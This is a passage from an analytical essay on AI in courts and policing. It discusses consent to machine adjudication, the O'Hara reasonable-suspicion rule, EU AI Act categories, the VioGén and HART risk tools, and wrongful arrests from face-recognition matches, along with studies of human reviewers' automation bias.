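Consistency is also useful only if the answers are right. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, followed the law in half of the runs of the damages experiment, about the same share as the judges. But it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming, apparently because it always favoured the state where both people lived. If Wyoming's courts had used it, they would have decided every such case wrongly. When human judges disagree, an appeal court can at least see from their conflicting decisions that something needs settling.

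A related worry is that the law could stop developing. Vos points out that an AI decision reflects the state of knowledge at one moment. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages like the one in Kansas, after lawyers and judges came to see them as unjust. A machine that had learned to apply the caps faithfully might never have helped to get them struck down, though lawyers could still have challenged them before human judges.

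### Vos on consent

Vos distinguishes decisions that a machine makes from decisions that a judge makes with a machine's help. He sees a problem with assistance, which many official documents treat as the obvious compromise. People have to spend time and money checking the machine's work, and if they check it properly, much of the saving disappears.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) said economics would inevitably lead to machines informing or directing routine judicial decisions, at first only where the parties agree. He would let people give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful public debate followed by legislation. Human judges would still make the final appellate decisions about people's basic legal rights and develop legal principles.

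Vos (2026) applied the same idea to private disputes in *AI in Arbitration*, a talk he gave that June. Businesses can already choose their arbitrator, procedure and the law that governs their contract, so he isn't unduly worried if they also choose a machine. Imposing one on someone in court is different, because that person may have a constitutional right to a judge.

This is a sensible line, but consent may protect people less than Vos hopes. Suppose an injured cleaner can have £8,000 from a machine today or wait two years for a judge who might award £10,000. If she can't pay her rent, she will probably take the machine's decision, and her agreement shows only that the court was too slow. A government could also get more people to agree by letting the queue for human judges grow. Vos himself expects that acceptance "will rapidly become automatic".

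Requiring both sides to agree to let a machine decide is also a problem, because one side often benefits from delay. An insurer that would rather pay in two years can refuse and wait for a judge. But if the law lets the claimant alone choose the machine, the insurer loses its right to a judge without having consented.

The timing of consent matters too. Under the AAA's rules, a party who has agreed only to ordinary AAA arbitration can still refuse the AI process after a claim arrives. Vos thinks that clauses requiring AI arbitration could become widespread, but a customer who accepts one on page nine of a phone contract has hardly made an informed choice. His favourite example of popular machine justice, eBay, has a similar weakness, because people who want to trade there have to accept its procedures. He says that eBay claims to resolve 60 million small disputes a year, and he doubts that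 humans decide them.

### Why assistance isn't always safer

Most of the arguments for a human judge assume that keeping a person in charge is the cautious choice. An invented example shows why it might not be. Software drafts decisions in 10,000 small claims and gets 400 of them wrong. The court has 500 hours of judges' time, which it can use in two ways:

- Assistance: a judge spends three minutes on each draft and signs it. If this catches one error in ten, 360 wrong decisions remain.
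- Replacement: the software's decisions take effect, and judges give a full hour to each of 500 appeals. If half of the people who wrongly lost appeal, and the judges correct four out of five of those errors, 240 wrong decisions remain.

Under replacement, most cases get no human attention, but the people who ask for it get twenty times as much. The result depends heavily on who asks. If only one in ten of the people who wrongly lost their case files an appeal, 368 wrong decisions remain, slightly more than with the quick signatures. The two arrangements leave the same number of wrong decisions when about one in eight appeals. Replacement is therefore most dangerous where the losers are poor, frightened or unable to understand the decision, and automated payment orders have the same weakness.

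Another advantage of open replacement is that people know no judge has looked at their case. Under the UK's new data protection rules, they can generally ask for human intervention when a decision is solely automated. If a judge instead signed an AI draft after three minutes, the person seems to have had a human decision already, and must first find out that the judge did not meaningfully review the draft.

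Supporters of assistance can reasonably reply that judges who regularly work through routine cases keep the skill they need to correct a machine. Judges who hear only appeals might slowly lose touch with ordinary disputes, and Vos worries about a future in which people can no longer check what a machine decides. A government could also introduce machine decisions with generous appeal rights and later raise the fees or shorten the deadlines. But signing drafts at three minutes each wouldn't preserve much skill either, so this reply supports assistance only where judges have time to work through the cases.

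The distinction between assisting and replacing still matters because it identifies who holds the power to decide, and there are strong legal and moral reasons to insist that a human being decide on imprisonment. The distinction is much less useful for ranking risks. A rule that forbids machine decisions but allows unlimited AI drafting could push judges in a busy court to sign drafts after three minutes, even where a machine decision with a free and simple appeal would leave fewer people with the wrong result.

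## Applying the distinction to police decisions

Even a judge who gives each case three minutes has a file, two parties and usually a duty to give reasons. A police officer deciding whether to stop a car may have a few seconds and a message on a screen. Officers also make far more decisions than judges. They decide whom to question, which call to answer first and which report to drop, and they rarely write down why. If a stop turns up nothing, no court hears about it. If a detective drops a burglary because software rated it unlikely to be solved, the victim may never learn that software was involved.

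Substitutive use of AI is harder to detect in policing than in court. An appeal court can compare a judgment with the evidence, but most police decisions produce no judgment and no appeal. Arrest is the main exception, because the arrested person can sue, and the officer then has to explain the grounds for the arrest.

### Whose suspicion?

The leading UK case on reasonable grounds for suspicion is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, decided by the House of Lords in December 1996 and reported in 1997. A constable in Northern Ireland had arrested Gerard O'Hara over a murder after a superior told the constable at a briefing that O'Hara was involved and ordered the arrest. The law required the constable to have reasonable grounds for suspecting O'Hara. The police argued that the order alone was enough, but the judges unanimously disagreed.

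The Court of Appeal's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Raissi* (2008) quotes the reasoning of Lord Steyn, one of the O'Hara judges. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law gives the power of arrest to the individual constable, who is accountable for using it.
2. So the grounds for suspicion must be in that constable's mind at the time of the arrest.
3. A bare request from a colleague of equal rank supplies no grounds, as both sides accepted.
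4. A superior's rank adds nothing to what the constable knows about the suspect.
5. So a bare order from a superior supplies no grounds either.

O'Hara still lost. His lawyer had chosen not to question the constable about the briefing, and the trial judge inferred that it had included enough detail. O'Hara then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which found that the arrest itself hadn't violated his rights. Four reliable informants had independently told the police that he was implicated, according to the summary of *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001).

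Mohamed Raissi had more success in challenging his arrest. Police arrested him ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when his brother was also under suspicion, and held him for four and a half days. The trial judge found that the arresting officer lacked reasonable grounds. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge that an officer can't establish reasonable grounds by saying that his superiors probably knew more than they told him.

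The same reasoning applies if the instruction comes from software. A screen that shows only a name and the word "arrest" gives the officer no grounds, and an officer who assumes there were good reasons behind it is relying on the argument that failed in Raissi. An alert stating that the man's car left the scene of a robbery two minutes after the alarm could be enough.

Police law requires less of an officer than assistive use requires of a judge. The officer must personally hold the suspicion but can base it entirely on information from other people. The threshold is low, and hearsay or information that later proves wrong can meet it. An officer who reads and sincerely believes a machine-written paragraph about a suspect might therefore make a lawful arrest without checking anything. But courts consider the source and context of the information, so it matters whether the officer knows that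 software wrote the paragraph. In the Maccabi Tel Aviv case, the force was wrong about the source of its false information about a West Ham match.

The protection also depends on the wording of the power. An older law for Northern Ireland required only that the constable suspect the person, and the House of Lords held in 1984 that a superior's instruction could produce that suspicion. A constable enforcing a warrant generally needn't question its contents, even if a court issued it in the wrong name, according to LCCSA's *Terence Joseph McGrath v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2001). In a Northern Ireland judgment published by Judiciary NI, a senior officer's authorisation let constables search people for munitions without individual suspicion. If an app were used to select people to search under such a power, the O'Hara rule would offer no protection, though human rights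 and discrimination law still might.

### Informants and colleagues in the United States

American courts consider more than what the arresting officer knew. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971) and *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court let officers act on a bulletin from colleagues without knowing the facts behind it, as long as the officers who issued it had sufficient grounds. If the issuing officers lacked those grounds, the arrest or stop is unlawful. Lord Steyn thought there was a strong argument for a similar rule in the UK, but concluded that the statute didn't allow it.

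An American officer could thus act on an alert that gave no reasons if a detective had studied the software's output, found good grounds and sent the alert. If the software sent it directly, there would be no colleague's grounds to rely on, so a court would have to ask whether the alert itself was reliable, much as it does with an informant.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told the police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found the gun, but the Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful. The caller's description was accurate, but anyone at the bus stop could have given it, and nothing in the call showed that the caller knew about the gun. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), a caller correctly predicted most of a woman's movements, and the court held that this justified stopping her, though it called the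 case a close one. An alert that correctly gives a man's name, address and car is, like the tip in *J.L.*, weak evidence that he has committed a crime.

Software can have a measured track record, unlike an anonymous caller or a superior's rank. An officer who knows that most of a tool's past alerts were right has some reason to trust the next one. But the officer needs to know what share of alerts are right, and suppliers may advertise a different figure.

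Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera that looks for hidden knives, and 20 of them carry one. The software flags 16 of the 20, along with 1% of the others, or about 100 people. It classifies 99% of the people correctly, but only 16 of its 116 alerts (14%) are right.

It is unclear whether 14% amounts to reasonable suspicion, since the law sets no percentage. The Court of Appeal noted in Raissi that police in an earlier case had arrested several people for an offence that only one of them could have committed. With seven such suspects, the average chance of guilt would also be 14%. But the police in the earlier case knew that an offence had been committed and that each suspect had some connection to it. If 14% were enough, police could use the camera to justify searching 100 innocent people without knowing of any crime.

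### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans using AI to predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, so police cannot base suspicion on such a prediction. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, and fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

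In Article 5(1)(d), "solely" refers to what the prediction is based on, whereas in data protection law's rules on automated decisions it refers to whether a person took part. A police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status therefore can't make this lawful by having an officer approve each result.

The *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include that example and another in which police score children partly on the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents. Adding one token fact to the profile wouldn't exempt the system from the prohibition, because any further elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful".

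The Act makes an exception for tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. This mainly covers cases where police have a reasonable suspicion. In one example from the guidelines, two people have discussed buying weapons on hidden websites, and software combines their cars' movements with data on places to help detectives assess a possible robbery. The human assessment comes before the tool's output, much as Judge Clark reaches a view before opening the tool's recommendation.

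The Commission doesn't apply that order strictly. It also accepts software that picks out someone in a crowd who seems to be preparing a crime, provided a person then meaningfully assesses the result. In this case the human assessment comes second, and the officer may see the behaviour as suspicious because the software has just flagged it. The Commission's better argument is that the software responds to what someone is doing rather than who they are.

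For the officer's review, the guidelines cite a 2022 CJEU judgment on airline passenger data. EU law requires a person to check each automated match individually, and the court held that this person needs objective criteria for telling false matches from real ones. This requirement is more specific than the O'Hara rule, but it covers only passenger data.

### People and places

Police tools that escape the ban can still be high-risk under point 6 of Annex III. It covers systems that law enforcement authorities, or others on their behalf, use to:

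- assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- detect lies, as a polygraph is meant to
- evaluate the reliability of evidence
- assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, on more than a profile alone
- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

Spanish police had a tool, Veripol, that came close to the second and third of these uses. It was meant to detect false robbery reports and was advertised as more than 90% accurate. The police stopped using it in October 2024, and the interior ministry explained that it lacked validity in judicial proceedings (Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025)). An officer who doubted a victim because of Veripol could have given a court only the software's result as a reason.

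The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines exclude much of what police software does from point 6. Crime maps, gunshot detectors, number plate readers and software that detects a fighting stance are outside it, as long as they don't assess particular people. The draft classifies tools by whether they assess a person, and, as with court tools, human approval doesn't change the classification. A victim's risk score is high-risk even if officers ignore it, and a crime map is outside point 6 even if patrols always follow it.

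A crime map doesn't name anyone, and a false gunshot alert wastes a journey but doesn't label anyone a criminal. But people who live in a district highlighted by the map still encounter the extra officers sent there. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, and police discover 10% of them with normal patrols and 30% with extra ones. By chance, police record 11 offences in one district and 9 in the other, so they follow the map and send extra patrols to the first. The next month, they record about 30 offences there and about 10 in the other district. The map appears to have been right, although both districts had the same number of offences.

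A place score can also become part of an officer's suspicion of a person. If software adds the local crime rate to a resident's profile, the Commission treats the software as assessing a person. But an officer can also take the crime rate into account herself when deciding whether someone is suspicious. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area isn't enough to justify a stop but can count alongside behaviour such as running from the police. If an officer regards a street as dangerous because of a map, the map has influenced the stop even though it didn't assess the person she stopped.

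Crime-linking software is another doubtful case. The draft excludes it even when it compares suspects' physical traits and social background, because it identifies a possible series of crimes rather than a named offender. But once police arrest someone for one burglary, a link to nine others makes that person a suspect in all ten.

Another part of Annex III, point 5(d), may narrow the gap. It covers software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches emergency services, including the police. It would not cover a gunshot detector that only marks a spot on a map, but it arguably would cover one that automatically sends a patrol car.

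Some governments feared that the guidelines would cover too much. According to the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in January Ireland spoke for a group of member states that worried that excessive compliance duties would make established police tools ineffective.

### VioGén

VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, scores the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. It is one of the world's largest police risk systems. It had about 110,000 active cases in September 2026 (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados*).

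The most detailed outside account is Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes the version then in use:

1. A woman makes a complaint, and an officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, such as death threats, weapons or extreme jealousy. Each is either present or absent.
2. The software multiplies each indicator that is present by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
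3. The total gives one of five levels: not appreciated, low, medium, high or extreme.
4. The level determines the police protection and how soon officers must reassess the case, from within 72 hours at the extreme level to every 60 days at the low one.

In an earlier version with published cut-offs, a total above 9.4 meant low risk, above 21.9 medium, above 34.7 high and above 45.3 extreme. The developers set the cut-offs so that the lowest ratings would miss few women at risk, most serious cases would be rated above medium, and the size of each group would be in proportion to the police resources available. A woman's "low" rating can therefore partly reflect a shortage of officers, though the word seems to describe only the danger she faces.

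According to Eticas, officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. This rule makes sense because wrongly lowering a level could lead to a death. But del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which Guardia Civil officers made the result worse by changing the algorithm's "low" to "not appreciated" without further enquiry. In 2020 Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, held the interior ministry liable for protecting the woman inadequately. The rule may have been different when the officers made the change, or they may not have followed it.

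Officers reportedly leave the level unchanged in 95% of cases, a figure that AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces to a 2014 study. Officials gave roughly the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Eticas concludes that officers are handing their judgment over to the system.

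That may be true, but the 95% agreement rate doesn't establish it, because the same rate can occur whether the tool's influence is weak or strong, as in the invented North and South courts. VioGén's officers also supply the indicators, so an officer who believes a woman is in danger can mark a borderline sign of jealousy as present and get a higher risk level without overriding the tool. A rushed interview can also produce a falsely low level that nobody has reason to question.

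Randomly hiding the score from officers would be unethical while women's safety depended on it. Police could instead have officers record a provisional risk level before seeing the software's, then apply the higher of the two. No woman would lose protection, and the records would show how often the officers' own levels differed from the software's.

The outcomes are mixed. In the New York Times investigation, 55 of 98 women whose killings the judiciary had reviewed had a negligible or low score, the levels that get the least protection. About 87% of active cases were at those levels in 2021. If that share is typical, the remaining 13% of cases accounted for 44% of the killings, about five times the rate among the lower-scored cases. Higher scores therefore seem to identify more dangerous cases, and the extra protection may have prevented some killings among them.

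The ministry never took up Eticas' offer of a free internal audit, so Eticas worked without the ministry's data and interviewed women who had been through the system. According to its *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, 80% of them reported problems with the system and only 35% knew their score. A woman who doesn't know she is rated low risk can't point out what the officer missed. Eticas also notes that a Spanish law requiring oversight of automated government decisions applies only when no human takes part, so it doesn't cover VioGén when an officer confirms the risk level.

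Spain replaced the system with VioGén 2 in October 2024, and a new protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model removes the "not appreciated" level. This at least stops the police from telling a woman who has asked for help that they see no risk.

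In October 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was 0.85% in 2021, and a small share isn't an error in itself, since the top levels are meant for rare cases. In November Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*). Those records could be more informative than the share of high ratings, because an officer can't correct for a fault she doesn't know about. The ministry is also preparing new risk factors after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*), but the next government will have to introduce them.

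### Durham's HART

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) until 2020. HART combined 509 decision trees trained on about 104,000 earlier custody records. It used 34 facts, mostly about a suspect's age and criminal history, to predict whether the suspect would commit a serious offence within two years, a less serious one or none. Suspects predicted to commit a less serious offence could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement. The custody officer made the decision.

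A woman can go without protection if VioGén rates her risk as low, whereas a suspect could lose a second chance if HART predicts a high risk. HART's developers deliberately made it more likely to overstate danger than to understate it, so its mistakes mainly harmed suspects. It also initially used part of the suspect's postcode, which critics said could penalise people for living in heavily policed areas.

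An officer would have found HART's predictions hard to explain, because no single tree among the 509 determined the result. VioGén's sum is simpler, but its developers declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula. In both cases, the officer could list the facts entered but not say which ones mattered. The Commission's draft would classify a tool like HART as high-risk, since one of its examples is a reoffending score for young suspects in custody.

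### Sorting police tasks

The table applies the five criteria to six common tasks and gives each criterion's answer to the question of who decides.

| Task | Formal authority | Step | Influence | Reasons | Freedom to depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning shifts | Supervisor | Tool | Usually tool | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Linking crimes | Detective | Detective | Depends on the links it misses | Detective | Detective, for links shown |
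| Dispatching patrols | Dispatcher | Tool, if it ranks calls | Probably tool at busy times | Doubtful | Little time |
| Listing suspects | Detective | Tool | Depends on who is left out | Detective, if other facts support the name | Doubtful for people left out |
| Scoring victims' risk | Officer | Tool | Not measured | Shared | In VioGén, upwards only |
| Automatic traffic fines | Police or another authority | Tool | Tool | Tool | Driver can object afterwards |

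Shift-planning software often replaces the decision-maker, but this seldom matters. A supervisor who approves every rota without reading it lets the software decide who works when. The Commission's draft treats shift planning as an ancillary administrative task. The replacement would matter more if the rota regularly left one district without a night patrol.

Dispatch is more troubling because a wrong ranking can cause harm before anyone notices. Software that detects distress in callers' voices may rate a woman as calm when she is whispering because her attacker is in the next room. A dispatcher with two calls waiting might hear the fear in her voice, but one with twenty may never listen to the lowest-ranked calls. Adding dispatchers would therefore improve human control more than adding an override button.

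Software that links crimes or lists suspects raises the same difficulty as Judge Brown's search tool. A detective can check what the software suggests, by comparing two burglary files or looking for a suspect's alibi, but she can't easily check what it left out. Suspect lists are more dangerous than crime links because they can single out people with no other connection to the crime. The O'Hara rule is useful here because being on a list shouldn't justify an arrest unless the detective also knows why the person is on it.

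Automatic traffic fines come closest to openly replacing the decision-maker. A camera measures a car's speed, software compares it with the limit, and the owner gets a fine, perhaps without anyone in the police looking at the case. The Commission's draft excludes such software from point 6, and its earlier guidelines exclude predictions of petty traffic offences from the ban. Full automation is fairly easy to defend for speeding if a law authorises it, because the speed limit is a number, an inspector can test the camera, and a driver who objects can get a hearing. The weakness, as with German payment orders, is that some people pay incorrect fines because they find the paperwork too daunting.

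Detecting phone use differs from detecting speeding, though the draft groups them together, because the software has to judge from a photograph whether the dark object in a driver's hand is a phone. An officer should look at each picture before the force issues a fine, but may soon be approving hundreds an hour. The force could check whether the officer is still looking by occasionally adding a picture of a driver holding a wallet.

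## Face recognition matches and the decision to arrest

It is hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger, and an arrest can depend on it. Police policies often call a face recognition match an investigative lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone but not proof of who they are. The match can still end up as the only real evidence against that person if nothing the police do afterwards would reveal that the software had picked the wrong one.

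### From image to arrest

When police search for an unknown suspect, the path to an arrest can have six steps:

1. Search image: an investigator takes a still of the suspect, often from a security camera, and may crop or brighten it.
2. Candidate list: software compares the face with a database, such as custody or driving licence photographs, and returns the most similar faces.
3. Threshold: the operator may set a minimum similarity score. A low one lets in more lookalikes, and a high one is more likely to leave out the right person.
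4. Human comparison: an examiner picks one candidate or rejects them all, and a colleague may check the choice.
5. Line-up: a detective shows a witness the candidate's photograph among photographs of other people, called fillers.
6. Warrant: in the United States, the detective may describe the evidence to a judge and ask for permission to make the arrest. In England and Wales, officers can usually arrest without a warrant, so no judge sees the evidence first.

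People make choices throughout a face recognition search. Different choices can produce different identification evidence, according to an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers.

Suppose a database holds a million faces, and the software wrongly scores one stranger in 100,000 above the match threshold. A search will then return about ten innocent people. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, including the top match.

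### When a witness sees the person the software picked

In 2018 a security camera filmed a man stealing from a Detroit watch shop. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that software wrongly matched the video to Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. A security contractor then picked Williams from a photo line-up, though she had seen the theft only on video.

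Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face recognition match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented him in his lawsuit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the suit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application.

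The contractor made the identification by comparing the video with a photograph, as the software had already done to produce the match. The match and the identification were therefore not independent pieces of evidence, although they appeared to be.

A witness who saw the crime adds more, because she has her own memory of the culprit. The difficulty is that the software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so even an honest witness with a good memory may pick an innocent lookalike. The value of an identification therefore depends on this ratio:

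strength = P(witness picks the suspect, if guilty) / P(witness picks the suspect, if innocent)

In an invented example, a witness picks a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through phone records, and he looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, she picks him 5% of the time when he is innocent. The strength of her identification is the ratio of these rates, 12. If software found him because of his face, she might pick him 40% of the time when he is innocent, and the strength falls to 1.5. If the chance of guilt was 50% before the line-up, her identification raises it to 92% for the suspect found through phone records but only to 60% for the one found by software.

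The order of events matters too. In the bail case described earlier, the woman named her former partner before anyone ran the software. Her account didn't depend on the match, so the two support each other.

American courts don't necessarily discount a witness's choice when face recognition led police to the suspect. In 2023 Detroit police ran gas station video of a carjacking through face recognition and put a file photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up. The victim picked her, and police arrested the wrong woman. The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) describes a brief in which the organisation argued that the false match had tainted the investigation. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's suit in August 2025 because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Since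 Woodruff had to prove her case, the ruling doesn't mean that a match and a line-up are always enough for probable cause.

### Arrests without other evidence

The Washington Post investigation *Arrested by AI*, published in January 2025, showed that the problem went well beyond Detroit. According to Fortune (2025), it found that 15 police departments in 12 states had ignored local standards and arrested people after a match without other evidence. In most cases they also failed to check basic facts such as alibis. At the time, the Post knew of eight people police had wrongly arrested. Six of those cases involved problematic witness statements, according to Slashdot's summary, *Arrested by AI* (2025).

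By June 2026 the ACLU of Florida had counted 15 known cases. In one, police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police let an AI system "stand in for an investigation". Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of number plate records didn't place his car near the restaurant. His lawyers say the police concealed evidence like this when they applied for the warrant.

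*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another wrongful arrest, this one by the Jacksonville sheriff's office. The arrest cost the man $45,000. In Tennessee, US marshals arrested a grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

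These cases can't show how often matches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody has a full count of either the wrongful arrests or the correct ones. The known number of wrongful arrests is probably too low, since some defendants never learn that police used face recognition.

### How well people check a match

Police usually answer concerns about false matches by pointing out that a person reviews the matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on that task. Participants saw a passport photograph and eight candidates that software had chosen from a large passport database. They had to find the same person or decide that the person wasn't there. Half of the sets of candidates included the person.

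| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |
| Passport staff who reviewed such lists at work | 24 | 48% |
| Untrained people | 48 | 48% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly better than the passport staff. Years in the job made no difference. The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong face less often, which is the mistake that matters most before an arrest. But the study tested only seven examiners, and everyone had just 18 seconds per list. Police examiners can take longer, but their images are often worse than passport photographs.

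The people in the experiment also didn't know which candidate the software ranked highest. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied how seeing a verdict affects reviewers in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed answers from 343 on 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no label. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and were told that the verdict came from a computer or from a human. Half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown "same person" for a given pair and the other half "different people", so the labels contained no useful information.

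| Label | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer called them the same, but they didn't measurably reduce volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Inattention therefore doesn't seem to be the cause, so telling reviewers to concentrate harder may not help much. The effect may also be larger for poor images. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software's verdict swayed people more when masks covered part of the face.

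Some deference to face recognition software is sensible when it is accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) truthfully told 129 people that a simulated system was right 92% of the time. Participants scored 65% alone and 79% after seeing its answers, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. But they were poor at catching its mistakes. In the 774 trials where it was wrong, they abandoned a correct first answer 138 times.

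Dropping the reviewer and trusting the software would improve accuracy in this experiment, where half of the pairs showed the same person. In a police search, though, the culprit may not be in the database at all. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 mock examiners a photograph of a real suspect and three lookalikes from the internet. Only a quarter rejected all three lookalikes. Random confidence scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom participants picked. In a separate task, participants most often picked the candidate who supposedly had a record of similar crimes.

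Human reviewers compare the same two images as the software. Howard and colleagues suggest that the same facial features may mislead both, which would make some of the software's errors especially hard for people to spot. Even a perfect examiner couldn't tell from the images that a lookalike was in another city on the day of the crime.

### Human review in British and EU law

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. When the software raised an alert, an officer compared the images before deciding whether to approach the person. A lower court had relied partly on this check when it found that the force had met its legal duty to consider discrimination.

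The Court of Appeal disagreed. It observed that people also make mistakes when they identify others, and held that the force should have tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It also ruled the force's use of live face recognition unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and because the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. The court didn't ban the technology, and it didn't decide when a match justifies an arrest, because police had not arrested Ed Bridges, who brought the case.

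A live alert is easier to check than a search result, because the officer mainly needs to know whether the passer-by is the person on the watchlist. A fingerprint or an identity document can often confirm this, though White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photographs. In a search for an unknown suspect, a driving licence could confirm Robert Williams's identity, but not whether he had stolen any watches.

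The O'Hara rule on reasonable suspicion doesn't expressly require a second source, so a clear image and a strong resemblance might be enough for an arrest in the UK. The UK's safeguards on solely automated decisions don't apply if the officer was meaningfully involved in the decision. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police face recognition.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a high-risk system that identifies people at a distance unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The exemption could remove the two-person check in cases where a mistaken match leads to an arrest.

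It is important that the rule requires the two reviewers to work separately. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a human's verdict swayed people about as much as a computer's. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found that people followed the decision of a supposed expert, and that being good with faces didn't protect them. Two reviewers therefore give less protection than they seem to if the second knows what the first decided. Ideally, neither would know which candidate the software ranked highest.

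The EU AI Act bars police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face recognition match, and its exemption for police doesn't apply to this rule. The rule already covers live use in public places, which the Act restricts to a few purposes such as finding kidnap victims or suspects in serious crimes. For searches of recorded images, it is among the high-risk duties postponed to December 2027. Police will also need authorisation from a judge or similar authority for some of those searches, but not for an initial search to identify a suspect based on facts linked to the crime, such as the search that led to Williams.

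The word "solely" leaves a gap here too, because the Act doesn't require other evidence to be independent of the match. Police could argue that they had a match and a witness, even if the witness only picked the lookalike the software had found.

### Corroboration in American law

Detroit closed that gap when it settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change of policy. The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Under its main rules:

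- Police may not arrest someone, or request a warrant, based only on a match, or on a match plus a line-up. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that there is reliable evidence against the suspect apart from the match.
- The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's.
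- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead.
- The warrant request must include a report on the search, including any defects in the image and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database.

The last detail is useful because if a search returns only one of a person's five photographs, the match may be a chance resemblance. Detroit also limits searches to serious crimes such as robbery and home invasion, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would no longer qualify.

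Detroit's history suggests that sign-offs alone are a weak safeguard. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. They arrested Woodruff three years later. If the reviewers followed the policy, three sign-offs didn't prevent her arrest. The 2024 rule on line-ups would have prohibited it unless police had other evidence against her.

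The settlement binds only Detroit, and the court's power to enforce it ends in June 2028. Maryland adopted a similar principle in 2024, when it passed a law barring police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill on matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

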